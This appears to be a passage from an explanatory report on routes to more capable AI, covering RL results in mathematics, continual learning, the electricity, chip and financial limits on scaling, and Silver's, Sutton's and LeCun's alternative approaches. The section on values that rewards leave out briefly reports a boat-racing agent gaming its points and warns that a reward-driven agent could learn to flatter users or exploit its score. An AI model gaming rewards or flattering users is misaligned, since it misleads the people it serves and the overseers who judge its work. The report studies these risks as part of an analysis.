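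Results like these show that models can do more than repeat what people have written, since no training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They don't strictly refute Yue and colleagues, whose claim was about what a base model can produce in a few hundred or a thousand attempts, and nobody has published that comparison for the strongest systems. They also don't isolate the effect of RL, because these systems benefit from better pretraining, long reasoning, software tools and the mathematicians working with them.

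They do lend some support to Pachocki's argument. Mathematical research involves many decisions about which approach to pursue long before anything can confirm them, so models must have become better at judging unfinished work of this kind.

But mathematics satisfies both of Patel's conditions about as well as any field can. A checker can reject a false proof, and a system can retry an unchanged problem as often as its budget allows. Some of the successes also depended on methods people had already found. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) describes AI-assisted searches that used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 to raise the record rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32.

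The proofs don't test what happens when no checker reports a mistake, when an action can't be undone, or when success depends on other people's reactions. They also give little evidence about choosing a goal, because a system that proves a famous conjecture starts from a question that people had already judged worth answering. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese report on the September discussion, describes a distinction drawn by Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten. He separates research with a clear goal that a system can optimize from research whose goal nobody can specify in advance. His example of the second kind is the move from trying to solve intelligence through games to predicting the next token of text. Optimizing an existing score would not have led researchers to make that move.

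### Learning after training

A new employee improves over months by learning how the organization works and which mistakes to avoid. Continual learning would let an AI system do the same. Most models today learn from what they read during a session, but their parameters stay fixed, so what they learned is lost when the session ends unless someone saves it as text.

Pachocki sees no need for a radically different approach. He says models already learn within a session, that RL teaches them to do it more efficiently, and that continual learning is "exactly what we are working toward". If a session could hold six months of work, a model might not need to change its parameters.

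Patel doubts that this can scale, because storing a whole session takes a lot of memory. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, each token in the session takes up about 320 kilobytes, so a million tokens would need 320 gigabytes. In pretraining, the same model stored about 0.075 bits per token, some 35 million times less. Newer designs need less memory per token, but Patel's more basic point is that people learn by keeping a few useful lessons and forgetting the rest.

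Putting those lessons into the parameters creates a different problem, called catastrophic forgetting. The same parameters support many skills, and an update that improves one skill takes no account of the rest. A simple approximation shows why small updates become dangerous when there are many of them. Near the settings that suited the old skills,

increase in loss on old skills ≈ ½ · h · d²

where d is how far the parameters have moved and h measures how sensitive the old skills are to movement in that direction. One tiny update does almost no harm. But if 300 updates of equal size all push in the same direction, d is 300 times as large and the harm 90,000 times as large. If the updates point in random directions, the harm is only about 300 times as large. A model that keeps learning about one company's work is closer to the first case.

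This fits 张's account of the September discussion, in which O'Neill said that models begin to lose older, general abilities after several hundred small updates. This happens both when they imitate examples and in on-policy distillation, where a model writes its own attempts and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. RL changes the parameters much less, so it preserves more of these abilities but adds little new knowledge. A developer who used RL to teach a model a firm's procedures would therefore put its general abilities at less risk, but the model would learn the procedures slowly.

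Millidge said the underlying conflict is between plasticity (the ability to change) and stability. A model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving, so developers keep training new base models. The three researchers expected the time between releases to shrink from about three months to a week, a day and finally an hour, at which point continual learning would in effect be solved.

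Cursor already works somewhat like this. O'Neill said the company tests an updated version of its Composer model every five hours and releases it only if it has improved. Patel also cites Cursor's model for suggesting edits, which learns from more than 400 million requests a day. It learns the same thing from each request, namely which edits programmers accept.

Faster releases would help much less with what a model can learn from only one customer. A single office may produce enough experience in a week for a person to learn from, but not enough for today's training methods, and other customers would have no use for what the model learned. Each customer could have a separate model, but each model would then have to go through hundreds of small updates without losing earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls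 this problem "totally curable" with a different way of training networks.

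## Electricity, chips and money

Longer training runs, frequent retraining and separate models for each customer would take more electricity, chips and money. People who call this growth unsustainable may mean that the world can't supply enough electricity and chips, that nobody will pay for it, or that it does too much harm to the climate and to other electricity users. Each objection needs different evidence. A training run ten times larger than today's might be feasible and profitable but still add to emissions, while one a million times larger is impossible with today's methods, however much anyone spends.

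### How much electricity data centers use

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). That is an average of 55 gigawatts (GW), or about 1.5% of the 31,779 TWh that the world used that year, a total that Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026) takes from the think tank Ember. AI accounts for only part of the 485 TWh, because data centers also run websites and video services and store company records. But electricity use at AI-focused sites grew by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for data centers as a whole.

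The IEA's November 2026 outlook expects data centers to use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. The agency's earlier report projected 950 TWh, or around 3% of world demand, and expected use at AI-focused sites to triple. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) notes that the new figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, so it is a projection based on governments' stated policies, not a limit.

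Even current electricity use is uncertain. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (2026) cites the Energy Institute's figure of 788 TWh, over 60% more than the IEA's. The IEA wants technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically, which would help resolve such differences.

The largest AI data centers now each draw about as much power as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates their capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements.

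| Site | Capacity in November 2026 | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 MW | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | – | 2,263 MW in 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico (OpenAI) | – | 1,750 MW in 2028 |

San Diego uses about 800 megawatts (MW) on average. The table's figures cover only the computing hardware, but cooling and other equipment typically add 20–40% at peak. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

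### What developers use the power for

A developer uses only a small share of its power to train the models it releases. In the 2026 interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimates that leading developers have used about 50% of their compute for research experiments, 10% for developing the finished models and 40% for serving users.

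By this account, Anthropic pretrained Claude Mythos on less than 200 MW for about two months, which comes to at most 290 GWh. Anthropic began 2026 with just under 2 GW of compute, which would use about 17,500 GWh in a year at full power, or 60 times as much as the pretraining run. RL for Mythos drew even less power at any one time than pretraining did, though it is less clear whether it used less compute in total.

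Dylan Patel gives several reasons why Anthropic did not use all its compute for one run, including that distant sites are hard to coordinate and that generating more attempts during RL does not necessarily produce a better model. The second reason is consistent with experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which extra attempts per problem eventually stopped helping.

A rule that limited only the size of the final training run would save little electricity, because the developer could still use the same power to run experiments or serve customers.

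### How far training could grow by 2030

Epoch AI tracks two trends that give a rough idea of what is physically possible. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to *AI energy use*. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Computation per watt at the largest sites has therefore grown about 1.4 times a year.

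Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 GPU, and puts Colossus 2 at about 1.4 million. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that rate. The next table uses these assumptions to extend both trends for four years. Its last row applies the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

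| | Late 2026 | Late 2030, if the trends continue |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the largest site | 1.0 GW | 29 GW |
| Computing capacity | 1.4 million H100-equivalents | 160 million |
| Compute in a three-month run | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Text needed to pretrain with that compute | 120 trillion tokens | 1,300 trillion tokens |

The 2026 column shows how much compute a site could supply, but according to Kaplan, training most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, under a fortieth of that amount. When Epoch AI introduced its database of data centers, it made its own shorter-term estimate that the largest training run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents if the growth of training runs continued.

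The 2030 column is probably too high for a single site. The IEA counts 93 large "AI factories" with a combined projected capacity of around 50 GW (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*), and one 29 GW site would need more than half of that. Construction is also behind the trend. Doubling every ten months from today's record would require a site of about 3.6 GW by mid-2028, but the largest that Epoch AI tracks for that date is 2.3 GW. Developers could start other projects in time or spread a run across several sites. RL should be easier to spread than pretraining because each attempt at a task runs separately.

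New power supplies take years to build. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports delays for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines. Some American developers are building gas plants beside their data centers to avoid waiting for a grid connection. But an off-grid site needs spare generators, and the IEA calculates that developers must build 30–70% more capacity than they use. They also have to compete for turbines, and orders for them rose by 70% in 2025.

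Chips may be as hard to obtain as power. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to fetch parameters quickly, to last until at least the end of 2027. Dylan Patel points to an earlier stage of the supply chain, the machines that print the smallest features on chips. Only ASML makes these machines, and it depends on mirrors from Carl Zeiss. The two companies are on course to produce about 100 machines a year by 2030. Patel thinks they could make more with enough investment, but that suppliers this far from the customer respond slowly to demand.

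SemiAnalysis is still much more optimistic than the IEA. Dylan Patel expects the industry to add 30 GW of AI capacity in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028, for a world total above 200 GW. At full power, 200 GW would use 1,750 TWh a year, whereas the IEA expects all data centers to use 1,000 TWh in 2030. Chips don't run at full power all the time, but even at an average of 57% they would use the IEA's entire total and leave nothing for ordinary data centers, so the two forecasts are compatible only if the average is lower. The IEA takes more account of delays in the power system, and its central projection has barely changed in a year of booming investment.

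Text could run short as well. A pretraining run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 900 times as much text as Chinchilla used, which may well exceed all the good text people have published. Developers can substitute synthetic data or put more compute into RL, where the model writes its own attempts. RL then needs a matching supply of good tasks, which Microsoft found take a lot of work to prepare.

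### Five years of the world's electricity

If these trends continued, the largest site's computing capacity would grow about 116-fold by late 2030. Capacity that doubles every seven months would take nearly 12 years to grow a millionfold, the increase in RL compute that Ord estimated for one more GPT-sized improvement. As an illustration, Ord wrote that scaling up Grok 4's training a millionfold would mean replacing every GPU in xAI's data center with five new data centers of the same size and using five years of the world's electricity.

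Ord does not show the electricity calculation, but readers can check it using published figures. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 GWh and cost $490 million. A million times that energy is 310,000 TWh, or 9.8 years of world electricity use at the 2025 level of 31,779 TWh.

The answer is about twice Ord's because it includes scaling up pretraining too. xAI's chart suggested that Grok 4 used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining, so RL's share of the energy would be roughly 155 GWh. A million times that is 155,000 TWh, or 4.9 years of world electricity consumption. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) gives a lower figure for world consumption, 28,600 TWh, which would raise the result to 5.4 years. Ord's comparison is therefore about right for scaling up RL alone.

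It also understates the difficulty, because nobody could buy all the world's electricity. On 950 TWh a year, which is what the IEA expected all data centers to use in 2030, the run would take 163 years.

The calculation assumes that training methods never improve. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency for AI in general rises sixfold a year. If that rate continued, the electricity needed for the same result would fall by five-sixths each year. The table applies this decline to the 155,000 TWh and to $245 trillion, which is a million times RL's half of Grok 4's cost ($245 million).

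| Years of improvement | Electricity | Share of world use in 2025 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 155,000 TWh | 488% | $245 trillion |
| 1 | 25,800 TWh | 81% | $41 trillion |
| 2 | 4,300 TWh | 14% | $6.8 trillion |
| 3 | 720 TWh | 2.3% | $1.1 trillion |
| 4 | 120 TWh | 0.4% | $190 billion |
| 5 | 20 TWh | 0.06% | $32 billion |

After five years, the run would be possible but still very expensive. This result depends heavily on the rate of improvement. At threefold a year, the same run would still need 640 TWh and cost $1 trillion after five years. Nobody has measured the rate for RL alone. Better chips would further reduce the electricity needed.

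Ord's comparison rules out a millionfold increase in RL with the methods behind Grok 4. Models could still reach the same level of ability, but most of the improvement would then come from research into better methods, much more than from extra compute.

Smaller increases are easier to afford. If pretraining stayed the same and RL compute grew tenfold, a run like Grok 4's would cost about $2.7 billion. A hundredfold increase would bring the cost to about $25 billion, and a thousandfold increase to about $245 billion. The leading developers could probably pay for the tenfold increase now and the hundredfold increase with difficulty, which is close to Ord's forecast of one or two more tenfold increases.

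### Paying for every answer

If training a model costs T, the model gives n answers, and the computation for each answer costs c, then

average cost per answer = T / n + c

Grok 4's $490 million training cost comes to about 5 cents per answer if spread over 10 billion answers, or half a cent if spread over 100 billion. But the cost of computing each answer doesn't shrink as the number of users grows. If a short answer costs 1 cent to compute and a model learns to reason for 30 times as long, each answer costs 30 cents.

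Ord argues that the early reasoning models made this trade: their RL training was cheap, but their answers were much longer. Developers already spent more on running models than on training them, and they can't make up a higher cost per answer by selling more answers.

In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI accepts that new abilities often start out expensive to use but doubts that they stay expensive. It estimates that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls roughly 5–10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more with the newer model, so the total cost fell only about threefold over the eight months. That is about fivefold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range.

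Developers lower the cost of a task by training smaller models to imitate larger ones, teaching models to reason more concisely, and running them with better software on cheaper chips. If costs fell tenfold each year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first completes it would cost $500 two years later.

Epoch AI gives reasons to expect smaller savings than the trend suggests. Small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle elsewhere, so the trend may exaggerate the savings on real work. Models may also need to be a certain minimum size to act as capable agents.

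Ord and Epoch AI are partly describing different customers. Someone who wants last year's abilities can wait for the price to fall, but someone who always uses the best model pays for its long reasoning each time. The first AGI system might be too expensive for most uses, then become affordable within a few years. How much its starting price matters depends on what people charge for the same work.

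The IEA sees a similar pattern in electricity, where efficiency gains have not reduced total use. Energy use per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot uses less energy than running a microwave for 10 seconds. But reasoning, video and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much as a simple text answer. If efficiency improved tenfold in 2025 while electricity use at AI-focused sites rose by 50%, those sites did about 15 times as much work, measured by the energy each task would have needed a year earlier.

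### Revenue and commitments

Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 gives an unusually clear view of one developer's finances. Fortune, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. After an operating profit the previous quarter, the company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term compute contracts. Its net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes, so it is a poor measure of the cost of running AI.

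The filing also listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At $17 billion a quarter, that is more than 13 years of revenue. The comparison is harsher than it should be, because revenue is growing and the commitments fall due over time. If they fell due evenly over five years, Anthropic's ability to meet them would depend on its growth:

| Growth in revenue per quarter | Total revenue over five years |
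|---|---|
| 0% | $340 billion |
| 5% | $590 billion |
| 10% | $1,070 billion |

If revenue grew about 8.5% a quarter, it would total $895 billion, leaving nothing for salaries or other costs. Revenue grew about 47% in the third quarter, so the commitments are not absurd. But that was down from about 144% in the second quarter, and if growth kept slowing at that rate, it would soon be too low to meet the commitments.

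Dylan Patel's estimates help explain how Anthropic can sell its models at a large profit and still make a loss. A megawatt of compute costs about $10–15 million a year, and a megawatt that serves customers brings in about $30–40 million. If only 40% of the compute serves customers, revenue averages $12–16 million per megawatt overall, roughly what the compute costs. Short-term contracts cost more. Patel says SpaceX has sold compute to Anthropic and Google for $25–40 million a megawatt.

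OpenAI has said less about its finances. According to Quartz (2026), its Stargate program had reached about 7 GW of planned capacity and more than $400 billion in estimated investment, or nearly $60 billion per gigawatt. The company's finance chief argues in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that growth will pay for further research and infrastructure, but gives no figures for revenue or commitments.

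### Whether customers will pay

The argument that spending on AI will pay off starts with what the models already earn. Dylan Patel says that OpenAI lost money serving GPT-4 on older chips, but that newer models earn several times the cost of the compute that serves them. Many customers also gain more from the models than they spend on them. Meta, for instance, can use them to improve its advertising, where a small improvement is worth a great deal.

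OpenAI has designed its own chip, Jalapeño, for running models, and in the company's tests it produced more output per kilowatt than the commercial systems it was compared with. Friar expects greater efficiency to increase demand further. As useful work gets cheaper, a firm that once reviewed only its largest contracts can afford to review all of them. Economists use the term Jevons paradox for cases where greater efficiency raises total consumption.

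Higher consumption doesn't guarantee higher revenue, though. If the price of a task falls to a tenth, the seller earns more only if customers buy more than ten times as many. Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in a year even though the price of a fixed ability probably fell by a factor of 5–10. But much of that revenue came from new models with new abilities, so it isn't evidence that customers would buy enough of the old ones to make up for lower prices.

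Dwarkesh Patel calculates that if a gigawatt of chips could do the work of a million office workers who each earn $100,000 a year, it would produce work worth $100 billion a year, several times the cost of the compute. Dylan Patel replies that a million additional software engineers would lower what software engineers can charge. Dwarkesh Patel's calculation also assumes that AI can already do the whole job, which is disputed.

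The first counterargument is competition. Anyone can rent chips, download an open model and earn more than the compute costs, so a leading developer can charge a premium only while its models are clearly better. Dylan Patel warns that revenue per megawatt could stall if regulation or safety concerns keep a company from releasing its best model. Developers therefore can't easily cut research spending. One that stopped its experiments would look very profitable for a while, then lose customers to cheaper models.

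Investors are also taking on more of the risk. The four largest cloud companies spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, and Quartz reports projections of $600–700 billion for 2026. The IEA says data-center investment now exceeds what companies can fund themselves, so construction depends on lenders and their expectations of profit. At current prices, the computing equipment needed to add 100 GW a year would cost about $5 trillion. Dylan Patel also counts power plants and buildings for later years, and puts the total at $7–10 trillion a year, close to a tenth of the world economy. Introducing the interview, Dwarkesh Patel asks whether borrowing on this scale could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt some countries.

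Demand has been strong enough to justify much of the construction under way, but sales in 2026 can't show whether demand will support spending several times larger. Investors could also cut back while the technology is still improving, because companies have made fixed commitments against uncertain revenue. A financial crash would then slow AI progress for some years without showing that RL had reached a limit.

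### Emissions, bills and local power

In its November outlook, the IEA expects carbon dioxide emissions from data centers to rise by 70% by 2030, according to Kitson. Electricity use would double over the same period, so emissions per unit of electricity would fall by about 15%, though the improvement would vary greatly by region. The agency expects natural gas to supply about 60% of the electricity for large American data centers in 2030, and coal to supply nearly half for Chinese AI sites. It expects renewable sources to supply around 70% of the electricity for data centers in the European Union.

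Data centers produce a small share of the world's emissions. The IEA's earlier report projected that they would emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035, twice the current level and about 2% of emissions from electricity generation. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 emitted 150,000 tons and used 750 million liters of water. Those emissions are less than a thousandth of what all data centers emit in a year, so AI's climate effect comes mainly from the many other computations its chips run.

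A small share can still be a serious problem when other industries need to cut their emissions. Some of the new gas plants will run for decades. The IEA estimates that onsite gas could supply 15–27 GW to data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. It is uncertain whether AI will eventually save more energy than it uses. The IEA calculates that known uses of AI could save 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption, but only if companies remove the barriers to adopting them.

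The effect on electricity bills depends on the local grid. Where power plants and lines have spare capacity, a large, steady customer can lower everyone's bills by sharing the fixed costs. Where supply is tight, a new data center may force the utility to build more capacity, and prices can rise. AI sites are also hard to supply because their demand can swing by more than half of their capacity within a second. Batteries can smooth these swings, and the IEA expects data centers to install 20–25 GW of them by 2030.

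Regulators largely determine who pays for a new power line or plant. Developers often ask for a bigger connection than they need at first and fill the building with chips over several years. If a utility builds for the full amount and the chips never arrive, other customers may have to cover the cost. The IEA recommends tariffs that allocate these costs fairly, and faster connections for data centers that agree to cut their use when the grid is short of power. Friar says OpenAI will cover the infrastructure and energy costs of its Project Camellia in Georgia and pay for an independent public audit each year.

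## Proposals to learn differently

Some prominent researchers doubt that today's methods can reach artificial general intelligence, and spending hundreds of billions of dollars on those methods makes sense only if they can. In 2026, investors gave two of these researchers more than $1 billion each to try other approaches. David Silver, who led RL research at DeepMind, wants AI to learn from its own experience instead of from human text. Yann LeCun thinks that predicting words is the wrong way to learn about the world.

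### How AlphaZero learned without examples

Silver's best evidence is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) starting with only the rules. Its neural network assigns a probability p to each legal move in a position and a value v to the position itself, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Before each move, the program searches through continuations, using p to choose which moves to explore and v to evaluate the resulting positions. The share of the search devoted to each move, π, is usually a better guide to which move to play than p, because looking ahead exposes some of the network's mistakes.

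AlphaZero plays both sides until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Leaving out a small term that limits the size of the parameters, training then adjusts the network to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

The first part moves the value toward the actual result. The second moves the probability of each move a toward the share of exploration it received. If the network gave a strong move a 10% probability and the move received 60% of the exploration, training raises that probability toward 60%. The next search starts from better guesses, and the loop repeats.

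This loop avoids two problems that limit RL on language models. The network gets a detailed target for every move as well as one score for the whole game. Its opponent is also always equally strong, so it never wins or loses nearly every game, and the results stay informative however good it becomes.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong. The same design worked for chess, shogi and Go, although shogi has about 10⁷¹ possible positions and chess 10⁴⁷. AlphaZero also relied much less on raw search than its rivals. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while the leading program, Stockfish, examined 70 million.

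But the method was general only in that DeepMind could reuse it for different games. Each game needed its own training, and skill at chess did not carry over to Go. AlphaZero also needed exact rules to look ahead and a clear winner to learn from. A lawyer, for example, has no such rules for working out how a judge would respond to each possible argument.

### The case against starting from human text

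In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that maximizing a reward could be enough to produce intelligence in general. They reasoned that achieving even a simple goal in a complicated environment takes many skills. To keep itself fed, a squirrel has to recognize nuts, store them for the winter, remember where they are and deal with rivals.

The hypothesis is more convincing as a claim about what is possible than as a research plan, because it sets no limit on how much experience a machine would need. Evolution arguably did something similar, but it took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals.

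In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) offer a more practical version. They think AI gained breadth when developers moved from games to human text, but lost the ability to discover things for itself. For example, an agent trained only on the ideas of 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms. People got past those ideas by running experiments and changing their minds, and Silver and Sutton want AI to do the same.

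Their agents would learn from one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, rather than from short, separate episodes. An agent would also learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions. A health assistant could use this model to predict how a user's sleep and heart rate would change if it recommended a gym or a podcast, then choose between them.

Their main example outside games is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. This shows that experience can greatly extend what a system learned from people, but not that the system could have done without the human proofs.

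Events since 2025 have weakened part of Silver and Sutton's argument. They wrote that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing", but progress from pretraining has since sped up again. The systems that produced the new theorems of 2026 also started from human text, but they used RL too, and Silver and Sutton count learning from a proof checker as experience. They may still be right that imitation alone would not have been enough.

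### Where rewards would come from

Outside games, Silver and Sutton would replace judgments made in advance with what they call grounded rewards, which measure what happens. If an expert scores a cake recipe by reading it, an agent can never learn that a strange-looking recipe tastes wonderful, but it can learn this if the people who eat the cake supply the score. The first three columns of the table follow their examples, and the last adds ways each measure could mislead.

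| Goal | Judgment in advance | Grounded reward | How the reward could rise without meeting the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better cake | An expert reads the recipe | People report how it tastes | The agent adds more sugar every time |
| Learning Spanish | A teacher approves the lesson | Exam results | The student memorizes past papers |
| Getting fit | A trainer approves the plan | Heart rate, sleep and steps | The user walks on an injured ankle |

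Silver and Sutton anticipate this problem and suggest a reward that changes with feedback. In a simplified form, a fitness agent might try to maximize

r = w₁ · (heart-rate score) + w₂ · (sleep score) + w₃ · (step score)

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each measurement counts. The agent learns which advice raises r, while a slower process adjusts the weights to make the user more satisfied. If the user complains about a sore ankle, w₃ falls. A little human feedback can in this way direct a lot of learning that needs no human involvement.

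The proposal largely answers the objection that the real world provides no reward signal, since profits, exam results, error rates and energy use can all be measured. But a useful reward also has to reflect what the agent did. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent working on global warming could use carbon dioxide levels as its reward, but those levels depend on billions of people, so a single agent's effect would not be visible. Many grounded rewards, such as the results of drug trials, also arrive slowly, though Silver and Sutton say this delay may improve safety by slowing any self-improvement.

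### Values that a reward leaves out

Adam Marblestone, the former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that systems trained without human text could be more dangerous than language models. A model trained on human writing picks up an approximation of human values, which developers can then adjust. A system trained from scratch has only its reward to guide it. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, and they learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. A similar flaw would be dangerous in a system that ran a hospital.

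Silver and Sutton accept that some risks would increase. People would have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods, and reasoning that doesn't resemble human thought could be harder to interpret. But they argue that an agent could detect people's distress and change its behavior, and that developers could correct a bad reward before it did much damage. They add that this offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

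Correction works only if people notice the problem in time and the agent can't influence what they report. For example, an agent rewarded for a user's satisfaction could learn to flatter the user. RL can also teach a language model trained on human text to exploit its score, but the text gives the model some idea of what people want beyond the score. A system with no human data would have to get that idea from somewhere else.

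### Silver's company and Sutton's laboratory

Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to build what he calls a superlearner. According to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) by Cooley, the law firm that advised the company, the April round valued Ineffable at $5.1 billion and was the largest first round ever raised in Europe. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that four of the six had worked with Silver at DeepMind, three of them on AlphaStar, which beat top players at StarCraft II.

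The company's plan is more radical than the one in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which would combine self-discovery with the breadth of human data. Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, summarizes the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation" in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. The agent would learn everything from basic movement to scientific discovery "in a world built to teach it".

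Building that world may be the hardest part. Chess needs only a few pages of rules, but a simulation that could teach medicine would have to contain much of what people know about the body, and the agent could also learn any errors in it. The company has published no results showing how it would solve this.

Silver still wants to scale up, but with the agent's own experience instead of human text. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reported that Ineffable will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Google's data centers. Silver does not predict that language models will fail. When he announced the company, he wrote that other forms of AI were "in good hands" without him.

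Sutton has chosen a different route, founding Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. They told Sequoia Capital that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. If they are right, an agent has to keep correcting itself in the real world, however well it was trained in simulation or elsewhere.

They also want a different learning rule. In a simple predictor, ordinary training changes each weight by

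Δwᵢ = η · δ · xᵢ

where xᵢ is an input, δ is the prediction error and η is a step size shared by every weight. Oak Lab gives each weight its own step size, αᵢ, and learns that as well. Suppose a program predicts tomorrow's temperature from today's temperature and a random number. Errors push the weight on today's temperature in a consistent direction, so its step size grows. They push the weight on the random number back and forth, so its step size shrinks and the program stops learning from noise.

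The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that in Oak Lab's own tests, this method found the real pattern while noise misled ordinary training. The step sizes are one part of a larger design. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a summary of a talk by Sutton from the Alberta research institute Amii, describes an agent that learns continually in all its parts and keeps forming new abstractions to plan with.

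Oak Lab aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns in real time on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. At two bytes each, the parameters would take up 2 terabytes and fill the memory of 25 H100 chips, which together draw about 17,500 watts at full power. The goal therefore requires very different hardware as well as better algorithms. Of the major proposals, this one comes closest to rejecting scale, because Sutton wants to run a large model without a large data center.

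Sutton has become more critical of current methods. In 2025 he and Silver wrote that existing technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation. He now calls deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, he also argues that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs. This is hard to reconcile with the mathematical results of 2026, unless results checked by a separate program don't count as real discoveries.

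### Predicting states instead of pixels

LeCun objects to what language models predict. They work well on text, where a model can give a probability to each of perhaps 100,000 possible next tokens. A model can't do the same for every possible next frame of a video.

Suppose a camera is filming a tree in the wind, and one pixel is equally likely to turn black (0) or white (1). A model trained to minimize its squared error will predict 0.5, a gray that never occurs. Across thousands of leaves, the prediction becomes a blur. Newer video generators avoid the blur by producing one possible future, but they still have to draw every leaf, while a robot crossing the garden only needs to predict that the tree will stay where it is.

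LeCun's alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network called an encoder turns part of an image or video into a list of numbers, its representation. A second network, the predictor, uses this to predict the representation of a part it hasn't seen. Training reduces

loss = ‖P(E(x)) − Ē(y)‖²

where x is the visible part, y the hidden part, E the encoder, P the predictor and Ē a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Because the model never has to reproduce the pixels, its encoder can leave out details that nobody could have predicted.

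If the encoder turned every image into the same list of numbers, the prediction would always be perfect, but the model would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Using a slowly changing copy of the encoder helps prevent it, as does requiring the representations to spread out evenly in all directions. Litman (2026) explains in *The Annotated JEPA* that the second method is an attempt to replace engineering tricks with a more principled rule.

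Litman also notes that JEPA is less useful for text, because people leave out most irrelevant detail when they write. LeCun's argument is therefore strongest for physical tasks.

In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports LeCun's related claim that a four-year-old has learned more about the world by watching it than a chatbot has from all the text online. The comparison is less decisive than it sounds, because most of what a child sees is repetitive and people born blind learn to reason well without sight.

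### From prediction to action

To control a robot, a JEPA also needs to predict what each action will do. The robot looks at its surroundings, receives a picture of the goal and uses the model to predict the results of many sequences of actions. It picks the sequence that should bring its representation of the scene closest to that of the goal, carries out the first action, then looks again. The robot needs no reward and no practice at the particular task.

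Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the best-known test of LeCun's view that a system needs much less experience to learn to act if it first learns by watching. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 was pretrained on more than a million hours of internet video and then needed fewer than 62 hours of unlabeled robot video to learn the effects of actions. It could then control robot arms in new places without further training. The small amount of robot video it needed supports LeCun's view.

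The tasks in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) were simple, though. The robots grasped and moved objects, and the researchers gave them subgoals along the way. Someone who wanted a cup put in a cupboard would have to supply the intermediate goals, such as a picture of the gripper holding the cup.

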